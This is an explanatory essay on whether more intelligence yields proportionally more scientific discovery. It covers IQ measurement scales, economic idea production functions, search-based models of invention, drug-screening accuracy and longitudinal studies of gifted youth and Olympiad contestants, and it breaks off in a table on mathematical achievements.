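# Does greater intelligence bring proportionally more scientific discovery?

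## What "twice the intelligence" and "twice the discoveries" can mean

Scientific discovery depends on how many researchers there are, how fast they work and how able they are. Economists have compared the number of researchers with the growth of technology. Psychologists have followed gifted children into their careers, and sociologists of science have counted papers, citations and prizes. All of this work bears on whether twice the intelligence applied to research brings twice the discoveries, less than twice or more than twice.

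People have debated this question most intensely about artificial intelligence. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more capable than any human could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reply that it need not follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last and because research may run short of something other than intelligence. Who is right depends on how much discovery a given gain in intelligence produces. But whether twice the intelligence brings twice the discoveries has no answer as it stands, because "twice" needs a quantity with a unit, and neither intelligence nor discovery has one.

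### Why an IQ of 200 is not twice an IQ of 100

Doubling an IQ score had a clear meaning on early tests. Testers divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old who passed the tasks that twelve-year-olds usually pass scored 200. Modern scores are based on rank instead. Test makers give the test to a large sample, rank the results and fit the ranking to a bell-shaped curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (SD) of 15. The SD measures spread, and about two thirds of people score within one SD of the average, or between 85 and 115. A score of 130 puts someone in the top 2 per cent. A score of 200 would be 6.7 SDs above the average, where the curve predicts fewer than one person in ten billion, and no test maker has a large enough sample to support such a score.

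An IQ score conveys only rank. In *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, the psychologist Haier (2014) points out that someone with an IQ of 130 is not 30 per cent smarter than someone with an IQ of 100, because the scale has no true zero. Similarly, OnlineStatBook's *levels of measurement* explains that 80 degrees Fahrenheit is not "twice as hot" as 40, because the position of the scale's zero is a historical accident. In Celsius the same two temperatures are about 26.7 and 4.4, a ratio of six. Ratios between test scores likewise depend on the scale. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* (Beaujean, Benson and colleagues, 2018) describes a second common scale with an average of 10 and an SD of 3. A person two SDs above average scores 130 on the IQ scale and 16 on this one, so the same answers on the same test are 30 per cent above average on one scale and 60 per cent above average on the other.

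Psychologists disagree about what kind of scale IQ is. Haier calls it an interval scale, which normally implies that equal differences in score represent equal differences in intelligence. Beaujean and colleagues hold that the scores are at best ordinal, meaning that they only rank people. Haier's remark that a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same as a rise from 133 to 136 fits the ordinal reading better. He also reports a proposal by the psychologist Arthur Jensen to replace test scores with response times in milliseconds, which have a true zero. Halving a response time does double speed, but that need not mean doubling intelligence.

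Even ranking is doubtful for machines. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and argue that any single score depends on an arbitrary choice of how to weight those goals and environments. An IQ test may predict wider abilities in humans but not in a language model, which can beat the human average on the test and still fail at tasks that people find easy. Their argument rules out a single natural measure of intelligence but allows measures of particular abilities. AI researchers use one that has a true zero. It is the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts the doubling time of this length at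 four to seven months. Nobody knows how much more intelligent a system is when its task length doubles from one hour to two.

### Doublings that make sense

The simplest meaning of "twice the intelligence" is twice as many minds. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) found that research effort in the United States rose by a factor of 23 between the 1930s and the early twenty-first century, or about four and a half doublings. Even counting minds requires a convention, and theirs was to divide national spending on research and other intellectual products by the earnings of men with four or more years of college. This gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired, regardless of who did the work.

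"Twice the intelligence" can also mean a mind that runs twice as fast. There is no human example on that scale, but there is one in software. Anthropic's *Fast mode*, a setting for some Claude models, produces text at up to 2.5 times the usual speed from the same model, and the company says capability doesn't change. A mind at double speed does two years' thinking in one. It can also work through steps that depend on one another in half the time, whereas two minds at normal speed would have to wait for each other's results.

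The best available way to state a difference in ability is in SDs. Researchers with an IQ of 145, for example, are one SD above researchers with an IQ of 130, and we can count the patents each group holds. But Beaujean and colleagues stress that an SD describes how widely people are spread and is not a unit of measurement, so the step from 130 to 145 need not equal the step from 100 to 115.

The standard economic model converts greater ability into greater numbers by counting an able researcher as several ordinary ones. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds that implausible, and he seems right, because a thousand people who each lack an idea may still lack it when they work together. The conversion is less misleading where a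 job divides into many similar pieces.

### What to count as a discovery

The output side has more measures, and each leaves something out.

| Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Papers | Importance. A routine result and a new theory count once each, and researchers can split one finding into several papers. |
| Citations | Work that readers are slow to value. Counts also rise with the size of a field and the length of reference lists. |
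| Prizes | Most of science. At most three people share a Nobel Prize in Physics each year, however much physics advances. |
| Patents | Theorems, natural laws and trade secrets. Counts also shift with patent law and with firms' filing habits. |
| Technical performance, such as transistors per chip or crop yield | Anything off that one line, including new kinds of product. |
| Economic productivity | Knowledge without a market price. The figure also includes gains that owe nothing to discovery. |

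The choice of measure can settle the answer in advance, as it does with prizes. If the number of physicists doubled and physics advanced twice as fast, the number of Nobel Prizes in Physics would stay the same. Prizes can still help compare one scientist with another, but they cannot measure the pace of a whole field.

Economists mostly use the last two measures. For a whole economy, they usually use total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. Bloom and colleagues use it but grant that some of its growth may come from moving resources to better uses. They also study individual technologies and products, including computer chips and seed yields.

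Even with a good measure of performance, we still have to decide how much improvement counts as one discovery. Bloom and colleagues treat an idea as a proportional improvement, so a steady flow of ideas gives a steady percentage growth rate. By this definition, going from a thousand transistors on a chip to two thousand takes as much discovery as going from a million to two million. If we counted added transistors instead, the second step would be a thousand times larger. Bloom and colleagues admit that they chose their definition for convenience, and that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

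### Elasticity

Once both sides have a measure, economists express the relation as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in output for a one per cent change in an input, with the other inputs held fixed. "Proportionally more" means an elasticity of 1, where doubling the input doubles the output. Doubling the input multiplies output by 1.41 at an elasticity of 0.5, and by 1.26 at one third. Doubling the output therefore takes four times the input at an elasticity of 0.5, and eight times at one third. Any elasticity between 0 and 1 means diminishing returns, where each further unit of input still adds output, but less than the one before.

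An elasticity measures the percentage change in output when an input rises by one per cent. This works for the number of researchers and for their speed, but a one per cent rise in IQ has no fixed meaning. Studies of gifted people therefore compare groups or report the change in achievement per standard deviation. Converting those results into elasticities requires a further assumption about how ability grows along the scale.

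### An equation for progress

Much of the economic work rests on an equation that goes back to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones, the idea production function:

dA/dt = c · S^λ · A^φ

A is the level a technology or field has reached, for instance the number of transistors on a chip, and dA/dt is the rate at which it is rising. S is research effort, usually measured as the effective number of researchers. The constant c covers everything else that affects the rate. The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of progress with respect to effort at one moment, so doubling S multiplies the rate by 2^λ. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects the rate. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries speed up later ones; if it is zero, they have no effect; if it is negative, they make further progress harder.

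With invented values of 0.75 for λ and −1 for φ, doubling the researchers immediately raises the rate of progress by 68 per cent. By the time A has doubled, the negative φ has halved that rate, leaving it at 84 per cent of its original level even with twice the researchers.

"Twice the discoveries" can therefore mean twice the current rate of discovery or twice the level eventually reached. If S doubles and stays doubled, the rate rises at once by a factor of 2^λ. If φ is below 1, the level eventually settles at 2^(λ/(1−φ)) times what it would otherwise have been. In the invented case, the rate is 68 per cent higher at first, but the level ends up only 30 per cent higher. Cunningham and colleagues call the ratio λ/(1−φ) the return to research.

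The value of φ also depends on how technology is measured. Transistors sit on a chip in a grid, so the number per unit of area is the square of the number along an edge. If φ is −1 for the number along the edge, it is 0 for the number per area, so the same history counts as "harder" on one measure and "no harder" on the other. Tadepalli notes that the level of technology has no natural units. A change of measure like this one does not affect whether φ is below 1. When φ is below 1, a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain a constant percentage growth rate, which is what many economists mean when they write that ideas are getting harder to find. Tadepalli writes φ as 1 − β, and so calls ideas harder to find whenever β is above zero, even if φ is positive.

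The equation has no separate symbol for ability. If abler researchers count as more researchers, ability enters through S, and λ reduces its effect just as it reduces the effect of adding people. If they see approaches that nobody else would have tried, ability belongs in c, and doubling c doubles the pace of discovery. Cunningham and colleagues don't commit to a formula for how AI capability combines with people and computing power because, they say, the "returns to intelligence" are poorly understood.

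### Duplication, growing difficulty and shortage

Writers on the subject use "diminishing returns" for three different things. One is duplication among people working at the same time. If ten laboratories race to find the structure of the same protein, only the first to find it makes a discovery, so ten times the effort brings much less than ten times the progress. The equation represents this with a λ below 1. Duplication does not make the next year's protein structure harder to find.

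Discoveries can get harder to make over time even when there is only one researcher. A naturalist cataloguing beetles alone on an island duplicates nobody's work and has all the necessary equipment, yet each new species takes longer to find because the naturalist has already collected the common ones. φ represents this effect. Tadepalli gives an example from AI research, where removing duplicated text from training data was an easy gain that researchers can make only once.

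A shortage arises when some other input fails to keep up. Suppose a hundred astronomers share one telescope and a hundred more join them. Even if the newcomers have entirely different projects and the sky holds as many undiscovered objects as ever, the telescope can make no more observations than before, so the queue grows. A second telescope would solve this problem but would not help the naturalist. For AI research, Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, computing power and data as the inputs that could run short. The equation has no term for any of them, and economists who study such bottlenecks replace the single number S with a combination of tasks that cannot fully substitute for one another.

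Duplication, growing difficulty and shortage can each occur alone, but they are hard to tell apart in historical data. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why this is so for the first two. When growth is steady, the growth rate of technology equals λ/(1−φ) times the growth rate of the number of researchers, so the two growth rates reveal the ratio but not λ or φ separately. An economist who assumes no duplication, with λ at 1, will attribute the whole shortfall in discoveries to growing difficulty. Lowering λ to three quarters cuts the estimate of 1 − φ by a quarter, with no change in the data. Shortage can be mistaken for either of the others. If the supply of telescopes lags behind the number of astronomers for fifty years, a count of astronomers and discoveries will make it look as if astronomers had been duplicating one another's work or discoveries had been getting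 harder to make.

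## Discovery as search: more attempts against better attempts

Many discoveries come from trying things until one works. A chemist tests compound after compound against a bacterium, and a plant breeder crosses thousands of varieties and keeps the best. Economists model each attempt as a random draw from a distribution of quality, in which mediocre results are common and excellent ones rare. More researchers, or faster ones, make more draws per year, while abler researchers may instead draw from a better distribution. These two changes have very different effects, and the size of each effect depends on how quickly results become rarer as quality rises.

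### The best of 100 draws and the best of 200

Suppose that a battery maker tests 100 materials and uses only the best. If their quality follows a normal distribution, the best will on average be 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. Testing 200 materials raises that average to 2.75, so doubling the number of tests improves the chosen material by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

The answer depends on how quality is distributed. In an exponential distribution, results become rarer by a constant factor with each added unit of quality, while in a Pareto distribution this happens with each doubling of quality. With a Pareto exponent of 2, results at least twice as good are a quarter as common, which is a much heavier tail than in the other two distributions.

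| Distribution of quality | Expected best of 100 | Expected best of 200 | Gain from doubling the draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, in SDs above the mean | 2.51 | 2.75 | 0.24, and less at each further doubling |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 5.19 | 5.88 | 0.69 at every doubling |
| Pareto, exponent 2, minimum 1 | 17.7 | 25.1 | A factor of 1.41 at every doubling |

The best of 100 draws tends to lie near the level that one draw in 100 exceeds, and the best of 200 near the level that one in 200 exceeds. Doubling the number of draws therefore moves the best result to a level that a single draw is half as likely to exceed. In the exponential distribution, each doubling raises that level by the same amount, about 0.69 times the mean. In the normal distribution the gains shrink, so that going from one million draws to two million adds less than 0.14 standard deviations. In the Pareto distribution the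 gains grow in proportion to the level already reached. Jones (2022) proves a general version of the rule in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, showing that after a large number of draws K, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/K, whatever the distribution.

For a Pareto distribution, the elasticity of the best result with respect to the number of draws is one divided by the exponent. Here that is 0.5, so 1 per cent more draws raises the best result by about 0.5 per cent. For an exponential distribution, the elasticity falls towards zero as the number of draws grows. Doubling from 100 draws then raises the best result by 13 per cent, while doubling from a million raises it by 5 per cent.

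As with transistor counts, the choice of scale matters. If the logarithm of battery life follows an exponential distribution, battery life itself follows a Pareto distribution.

### How often a record falls

The economist Samuel Kortum used a single model of this kind of search to explain three trends in the United States. Industry employed more and more researchers and productivity kept rising, yet inventors in the country received about 40,000 patents in 1915, in 1950 and in 1985. Kortum presented this explanation in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997). He had set out the model's steps in an earlier paper, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994).

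In the earlier paper, researchers have ideas at a steady rate, and each idea is a draw from a distribution that never changes. An idea earns a patent only if it beats every earlier idea for the same product. The second idea has a one-in-two chance of doing so and the hundredth a one-in-a-hundred chance, because each of the first hundred ideas is equally likely to be the best. The expected number of patents is the sum of these chances, which is 5.19 after 100 ideas and 5.88 after 200, whatever the distribution. A constant flow of patents therefore requires research effort that grows by a constant percentage every year.

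Productivity depends on how much each patent improves on the last. Kortum shows that a constant flow of patents produces steady percentage growth only if each patent is, on average, the same percentage improvement, and that only the Pareto distribution has this property. In the idea production function, if each researcher makes one draw a year, λ is 1 and φ is 1 minus the Pareto exponent, so an exponent of 2 gives a φ of −1. Discovery gets harder here only because new ideas have to beat a higher standard; researchers don't interfere with each other, and the supply of good ideas never runs down.

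The tail may be much thinner than an exponent of 2 implies. Kortum reports that estimates of the elasticity of productivity with respect to accumulated research were generally below 0.1. At 0.1, doubling all the research ever done would raise productivity by 7 per cent. With elasticities that small, industrial research explains only 10 to 20 per cent of observed productivity growth. Either most growth has other sources or the estimates leave out much of what research contributes.

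### Counting finds instead of records

A record has to beat everything before it, but many discoveries don't. A treatment for malaria is worth having even if doctors already have an excellent one for asthma. If a discovery only has to clear a fixed bar, doubling the number of attempts doubles the expected number of discoveries. With normally distributed quality and a bar 3 SDs above the mean, 0.135 per cent of attempts succeed, so 100,000 attempts yield 135 discoveries on average and 200,000 yield 270. The same doubling raises the expected number of records from 12.1 to 12.8. Under the equal-odds rule in the psychology of science, each work in a scientist's career has about the same chance of success, as it would with a fixed bar.

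The economist Martin Weitzman built a model of growth in which new ideas come from combining old ones. The website New Things Under the Sun works through an example in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs. If 1 per cent of the pairs are useful, researchers who test them all gain 49 new ideas, which they can combine with the first hundred. Within a few rounds there are 153 million untested pairs. If each test costs a million dollars, the output of the American economy in 2020 would pay for only 21 million tests.

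From then on, the number of possible ideas no longer matters. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) concludes that growth is ultimately limited mainly by the ability to turn abundant potential ideas into usable ones. As long as 1 per cent of pairs are useful, testing twice as many yields twice as many useful ideas. However, the model does not guarantee that this share will stay constant. Complicated ideas may be harder to combine than simple ones, and growth can then slow or stop.

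Weitzman counts all useful ideas equally, which suits some kinds of discovery better than others. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives the example of the light bulb, which was valuable mainly because it gave better light than a candle. Counting it as a second useful source of light leaves out that improvement. For one product with one purpose, the best result so far is a better measure, and extra attempts bring quickly diminishing returns. A count makes more sense across many separate problems. Returns in science as a whole will depend partly on how often researchers open up a new problem, where almost any solution is the best so far.

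### Ingredients and recipes

Jones brings together Weitzman's view of new ideas as combinations of old ones and Kortum's view of research as a search for the best idea. In his model an idea is a recipe, and any selection from the available ingredients makes a recipe. Each new ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes, because it can be added to or left out of every existing one. Ten ingredients therefore allow 1,024 recipes, and twenty allow just over a million. If recipe quality follows an exponential distribution, each doubling in the number of recipes improves the best one by the same amount, so doubling the ingredients makes the best recipe about twice as good. If quality follows a normal distribution, doubling the ingredients makes the best recipe about 1.41 times as good.

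Steady percentage growth therefore no longer requires a heavy tail. If the number of ingredients grows at a steady percentage rate, so does the quality of the best recipe, for the normal, the exponential and several other common distributions. The pattern of growth still depends on the tail. Jones finds that growth accelerates without limit if the logarithm of quality follows a normal distribution. Progress is only linear with the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for lifespans and which has an even thinner tail than the normal. Researchers also have to add the ingredients, and Jones models this with an equation that has the same λ and φ as before, so duplication and growing difficulty can still slow that step.

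Patents can help compare the two models. With Kortum's heavy tail, new ideas are large improvements and a constant flow of them sustains steady growth, whereas with a thin tail the improvements are small, so the flow has to rise. In 2019 the US patent office granted 390,000 patents, 186,000 of them to inventors in the United States. Jones calculates that in Kortum's model the rise in patents would have made economic growth eight times as fast, which did not happen. Kortum had excluded foreign inventors' patents because they mostly reflect research done abroad, but Jones includes them because a country grows by using ideas from anywhere.

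Because patent law changed after 1980, Jones also looks at "breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier patents and relate to later ones. Their number rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, but it was fairly stable from 1950 to 1980 and then rose about eightfold by 2002. Much of the increase therefore came while the law was changing. The evidence favours Jones's model but doesn't rule out Kortum's.

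A more serious difficulty is that nobody could examine so many recipes. According to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, 266 ideas already have about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. Jones replies that researchers can dismiss most combinations at a glance, such as chicken ice cream, an example from the economist George Akerlof. Jones adds that chess grandmasters often find the best move among an enormous number of possible lines of play. The mathematician Henri Poincaré even wrote that useless combinations never enter an inventor's mind. Jones's result depends on researchers being able to tell what not to try, because if examining each recipe took time or money, resources could not keep up with the number of recipes and progress in his model would slow.

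### Raising the quality of attempts

Suppose that greater ability raises the average quality of attempts but leaves their number and spread unchanged. If an attempt must be at least 3 standard deviations (SDs) above the original average to succeed, 0.135 per cent of attempts succeed at first. Raising the average by 1 SD increases this to 2.28 per cent, about 17 times as many. Getting the same number of successes without improving quality would take about 17 times as many attempts. A rise of 0.22 SDs is enough to double the success rate.

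The advantage grows with the problem's difficulty. The same 1 SD improvement multiplies successes by 7 when the bar is 2 SDs above the old average, and by 43 when it is 4 SDs above. Doubling the number of attempts only doubles successes, wherever the bar is. If only the best result counts, the improvement raises the expected best of 100 attempts from 2.51 to 3.51 SDs above the old average. Matching that at the old quality would take about 2,600 attempts.

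These figures depend on the thin tail of the normal distribution. If quality follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, moving every attempt up by one unit multiplies successes by 2.7 wherever the bar is. If quality follows a Pareto distribution with exponent 2 and the bar is at 10, the same shift adds only 23 per cent. In a field with a heavy tail, where most of the value comes from a few exceptional successes, a small improvement to every attempt matters little and extra attempts are worth more. The gain is larger if ability multiplies quality instead of adding to it. Under the same Pareto distribution, doubling the quality of every attempt makes successes four times as common.

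The SD in these calculations measures the spread of attempts, not IQ scores. Search models do not specify how much a researcher's attempts improve with each SD of IQ. If each SD of IQ improved attempts by only 0.05 SDs, successes at the 3 SD bar would rise by about 18 per cent, and making more attempts would be a much easier way to increase successes.

### Choosing which attempts to pursue

Researchers can also do better by choosing well among the candidates they already have. Drug companies enormously increased their number of attempts without a matching rise in results. In the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many compounds per year, and from the mid-1990s the cost of testing compounds against proteins fell tenfold. Yet inflation-adjusted research spending per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

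Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, offer an explanation based on the accuracy of early tests. In their model, every candidate drug has a score on a laboratory or animal test and a true score in patients. The correlation between the two is 1 if the test ranks candidates perfectly and 0 if its scores are unrelated to the true scores. The company develops further only the candidates with the highest test scores, and testing more candidates lets it be more selective. Scannell and Bosley then calculate what share of the chosen candidates would work in patients.

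Over much of the range they studied, raising the correlation by 0.1, for instance from 0.4 to 0.5, increased that share more than testing ten times as many compounds. In some cases a change of 0.1 could offset a hundredfold change in the number tested. They suggest that most people in drug research would regard 0.1 as a small difference and might be unable to detect it.

Making a test more accurate can help more than testing ten times as many candidates. When test scores and true quality both follow normal distributions, the top-scoring candidate's true quality is on average its test score multiplied by the correlation between the two, with both measured in SDs above average. At a correlation of 0.4, the top scorer among 1,000 candidates has an expected true quality of 1.30 SDs above average. Testing 10,000 candidates raises this to 1.54, while testing 1,000 at a correlation of 0.5 raises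 it to 1.62.

Accuracy also determines how much extra testing helps. Scannell and Bosley find that testing many times more compounds helps a great deal when the correlation is high, but hardly at all when it is very low, because the company is then choosing almost at random. Using several weaker tests in series is a poor substitute for one accurate test. In an example where a tenth of all candidates are good enough, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 requires 14 candidates for each success. Three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6, require 70, and a smaller share of the drugs they select turn out to work.

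This is a mathematical model, and companies rarely know how accurate their tests are, because they can't give large numbers of rejected compounds to patients. Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that the average accuracy of available tests has fallen because accurate tests lead to cures, after which research moves to diseases that have only poor tests. They also suspect that experienced scientists often sense which tests to trust but give too much weight to cost and speed. If so, better judgement would bring more drugs from fewer compounds. However, judgement doesn't make mice respond more like patients, so at some point a company needs a better test.

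### When one attempt informs the next

Simple search models treat attempts as independent, but researchers who trained together tend to try similar things. If the qualities of any two attempts have a correlation of 0.5, the best of 100 attempts is on average 1.77 SDs above the mean, and the best of 200 is 1.94. Doubling the number of attempts then adds 0.17 SDs, compared with 0.24 if they were independent. Jones acknowledges that recipes with many ingredients in common may be similar in quality. He expects his result to hold if the similarity fades quickly as recipes become more different, but leaves the question open.

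Research can also improve the distribution from which later researchers draw. In *Artificial Intelligence and Recombinant Growth*, the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl cite microscopes and X-ray crystallography, which reveals the structure of molecules, as inventions that helped scientists make further discoveries. Kortum's 1994 paper leaves this effect out for simplicity. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* allows past research to improve the distribution, but only within limits, because too strong an effect would have prevented the fall in patents per researcher that Kortum set out to explain.

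Even a failed attempt can show where to look next. Suppose an engineer has to find a single break in a cable of a million segments. Checking segments in random order takes half a million tests on average. If the engineer instead sends a signal to the midpoint, the result shows which half contains the break, and halving the remaining section each time locates the break in 20 tests. To finish as quickly by checking in random order, the engineer would have to test segments 25,000 times faster.

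The better method also makes an extra person less valuable than a doubling of speed. With random checking, two engineers are as good as one who works twice as fast. With the better method, two engineers can test two points at once and divide the remaining cable into three parts, which cuts the search from 20 rounds to 13. One engineer working twice as fast still needs 20 rounds but finishes them in the time 10 would normally take.

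## Do more able people discover more?

Models of search show how much discovery could increase if researchers made better attempts, but not how much their attempts improve with ability. Most of the evidence on that comes from psychologists and economists who took people's test scores in youth and counted their doctorates, papers and patents decades later. For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists accepted the threshold hypothesis, the claim that above some level of ability, often put at an IQ of about 120, more ability no longer raises creative achievement. If this is right, scientists with an IQ of 160 would on average discover no more than those with an IQ of 125.

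Three kinds of evidence seemed to support the idea that, above a certain level, greater intelligence does not bring more discovery. In 1921 the psychologist Lewis Terman began selecting about 1,500 Californian children with very high IQs, whom he followed for the rest of his life. Many did well, but none won a Nobel Prize. Two boys his team had tested and turned down, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, each won the prize in physics. Around 1950 the psychologist Anne Roe gave difficult tests to 64 eminent American scientists. Their average scores were very high, but some scored far below the rest. Later researchers compared scientists' IQs with how often other scientists cited them, and found little or no relation.

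The lack of Nobel Prizes in Terman's group is weak evidence that ability stops mattering. Suppose that one child in 500,000 goes on to win a science Nobel, and that every winner comes from the top 1 per cent of ability. One in 5,000 of that top 1 per cent then wins, so a group of 1,500 can expect 0.3 prizes. Even on that assumption, most groups of Terman's size would have no winner. Terman himself did not conclude that ability stops mattering. Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, quote him in 1954 as convinced that great achievement in almost any field takes special talents backed by a lot of general intelligence.

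### How selection hides a correlation

Roe's study and the citation studies have another weakness, restriction of range. Universities had already selected these scientists for ability, so their ability varied little. Suppose IQ and research achievement correlate at 0.5 in the whole population, and only people with an IQ above 130 become scientists. IQ then varies about a third as much among scientists as in the population, while luck, funding and motivation vary as much as before. The correlation among scientists falls to 0.19, and about half of studies with 100 scientists would show no statistically significant relation.

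Each extra point of IQ in this example still brings the same average gain in achievement as in the population. This gain per point is the slope. It matters more here than the correlation, which measures how closely achievement follows ability, because the question is how much discovery greater ability brings.

Selection can also flatten the slope. A scientific career takes persistence as well as ability, so people who become scientists despite lower scores are likely to be unusually persistent. Their persistence makes up for part of the gap in ability, so ability appears to matter less than it does.

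Lubinski and Benbow, who direct the longest-running study of mathematically gifted children, attribute support for the threshold hypothesis to poor study design. In their view, a fair test needs a large sample, an exam hard enough to separate the able from the exceptionally able, several kinds of achievement rare enough to distinguish people, and enough years for careers to develop.

### A college entrance exam for twelve-year-olds

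The psychologist Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) describes its five groups, which together include more than 5,000 people. Most of them first had to score in the top 3 per cent on an ordinary school test. Able children bunch near the maximum on such tests, so Stanley gave them the SAT, the American college entrance exam, at age 12 or 13. Few had studied algebra, yet their scores were as spread out as those of students four or five years older. A score of 500 out of 800 on the mathematical or verbal part before age 13 puts a child in the top 1 in 200, and a score of 700 in the top 1 in 10,000.

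The study is one of the few that compare learning speeds. At summer courses, children who had scored 500 could learn a full high school course in three weeks, while those who had scored 700 could learn at least twice as much in that time. Twenty years after the test, 30 per cent of people with scores of 500 or more had a doctorate, including degrees in law and medicine, compared with 50 per cent of those with 700 or more and 1 per cent of the United States as a whole. The higher scorers learned at least twice as fast and were about 1.7 times as likely to have a doctorate, but this ratio doesn't measure how much more they discovered, because few people earn more than one doctorate.

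Patents and publications are closer to discovery. *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths* (Wai, Lubinski and Benbow, 2005) studied 1,975 people from the top 1 per cent of ability and found that differences within that group predicted doctorates, income, patents and tenure at the 50 leading American universities. Lubinski and Benbow later analysed more than 2,300 participants, dividing the top 1 per cent into quarters by SAT score. More than 25 years after the test, people in the top quarter were much more likely than those in the bottom quarter to hold a doctorate or a patent, or to have published scientific research. Even the bottom quarter was well above the national rate, which is 1 per cent for patents.

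The same pattern appears among the few who became academic scientists. Vanderbilt University's *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13* (2007) describes 18 participants who got tenure-track posts in mathematics or science at leading universities. They had averaged 697 on the mathematical part, and the lowest score was 580.

High scores can help people get into better universities and longer courses of study, and this alone might explain why high scorers publish more. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, therefore grouped 1,586 people from the top 1 per cent by their highest degree. In the bachelor's, master's and doctoral groups alike, the share with a patent or a scientific publication rose with the early SAT score. This suggests that ability matters beyond its effect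 on which degree people earn, though the comparison cannot rule out differences in motivation or family support.

Families chose to enter these talent searches, so the participants may not represent all gifted children. But the review *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* reports that researchers have found the same pattern in random samples, again without a threshold.

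This does not mean that most gifted children make discoveries. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) covers 1,650 participants about four decades after the test. Together they had published 7,572 refereed articles and held 681 patents, but only 4.1 per cent had tenure at a major research university. Lubinski and Benbow report that 4.3 and 7.5 per cent had tenure at research-intensive universities in two groups selected as the top 1 in 10,000. These two groups had had roughly ten fewer years to build a career, so the comparison probably understates their advantage. Even so, more than nine in ten people in each group did not have such a post.

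### Interests and working hours

In 1992 the study added 714 first- and second-year doctoral students from leading American programmes in science, mathematics and engineering. McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow (2020), in *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest*, followed them for 25 years to see who became a leader in their field. According to the review *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, leaders included full professors at top research universities, senior scientists in government and chief executives of technical companies. Early in graduate school, the future leaders had been more interested in science than the others were and less interested in other subjects, and had described themselves as more self-confident and dominant. They went on to work longer hours. These results are only indirect evidence about research, because someone can lead a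 company without making a discovery.

Interest may even make up for differences in ability. In *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues compared 586 of these graduate students with 380 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 as children. By their mid-thirties the two groups were about equally successful. The childhood test had identified people as promising as those whom leading universities chose with ten more years of evidence. But most of the graduate students would probably have scored lower at 12. If so, their interest in science and their training made up the difference.

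The kind of ability matters too. Lubinski and Benbow report on 563 participants who also took tests of spatial ability, the skill of picturing and rotating shapes. By age 48, 160 of them had a patent or a refereed publication. Their mathematical and verbal scores explained 10.5 per cent of the variation in which of four areas they had contributed to, and adding the spatial score raised this to 18 per cent. People with patents tended to be stronger in spatial than in verbal ability, while those who published in science and mathematics tended to be strong in all three.

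Ability and hours may also reinforce each other. If a scientist's output depends on several factors multiplied together, as Shockley later proposed, the same gain in ability adds more papers for someone who works 60 hours a week than for someone who works 30.

### From the Mathematical Olympiad to research

The International Mathematical Olympiad separates people even further along the scale. Each year, countries send up to six high school students to solve six problems worth seven points each. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced all 4,710 people whose last Olympiad was between 1981 and 2000. They recorded doctorates in mathematics, along with mathematical publications and citations up to 2015. The average score was 16 out of 42, with an SD of 11.3.

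Among contestants from the same country, each additional point was associated with 2.6 per cent more publications and 4.3 per cent more citations. When Agarwal and Gaule instead grouped countries by income, each point was associated with 4.5 per cent more citations. At these rates, citations double with every 15 or 16 points, or about 1.4 SDs of the contestants' scores, and publications double with about every 27 points.

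A contestant who scores zero at the Olympiad still has mathematical ability, so the ratio of two scores, like the ratio of two IQs, doesn't show how many times more able one person is than another. A contestant who scored 32 could expect about twice the citations of one who scored 16, in proportion to their scores, but one who scored 16 could expect only 1.4 times the citations of one who scored 8.

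The percentages are also only approximate. Many contestants never published any mathematics, and zero has no logarithm, so Agarwal and Gaule added one to every count before taking logarithms. The result therefore reflects both that high scorers more often become mathematicians and that they publish more once they do. About 22 per cent of contestants earned a doctorate in mathematics, and each additional point scored raised that share by 1 percentage point. If only people with doctorates published, and the additional doctorate holders had typical records, their entry into mathematics would account for about three quarters of the slope for both publications and citations. Much of the apparent difference in output per mathematician may therefore come from who entered the field.

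The appendix to Agarwal and Gaule's paper shows that rare achievements rise faster with the score. The last column below gives each gain divided by the average.

| Achievement | Average among contestants | Gain per point | Gain relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 21.9% | 1.0 percentage point | 5% |
| Doctorate from a top-ten department | 6.8% | 0.5 percentage points | 8% |
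| Invitation to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians | 0.9% | 0.12 percentage points | 13% |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | 0.03 percentage points | About 15% |

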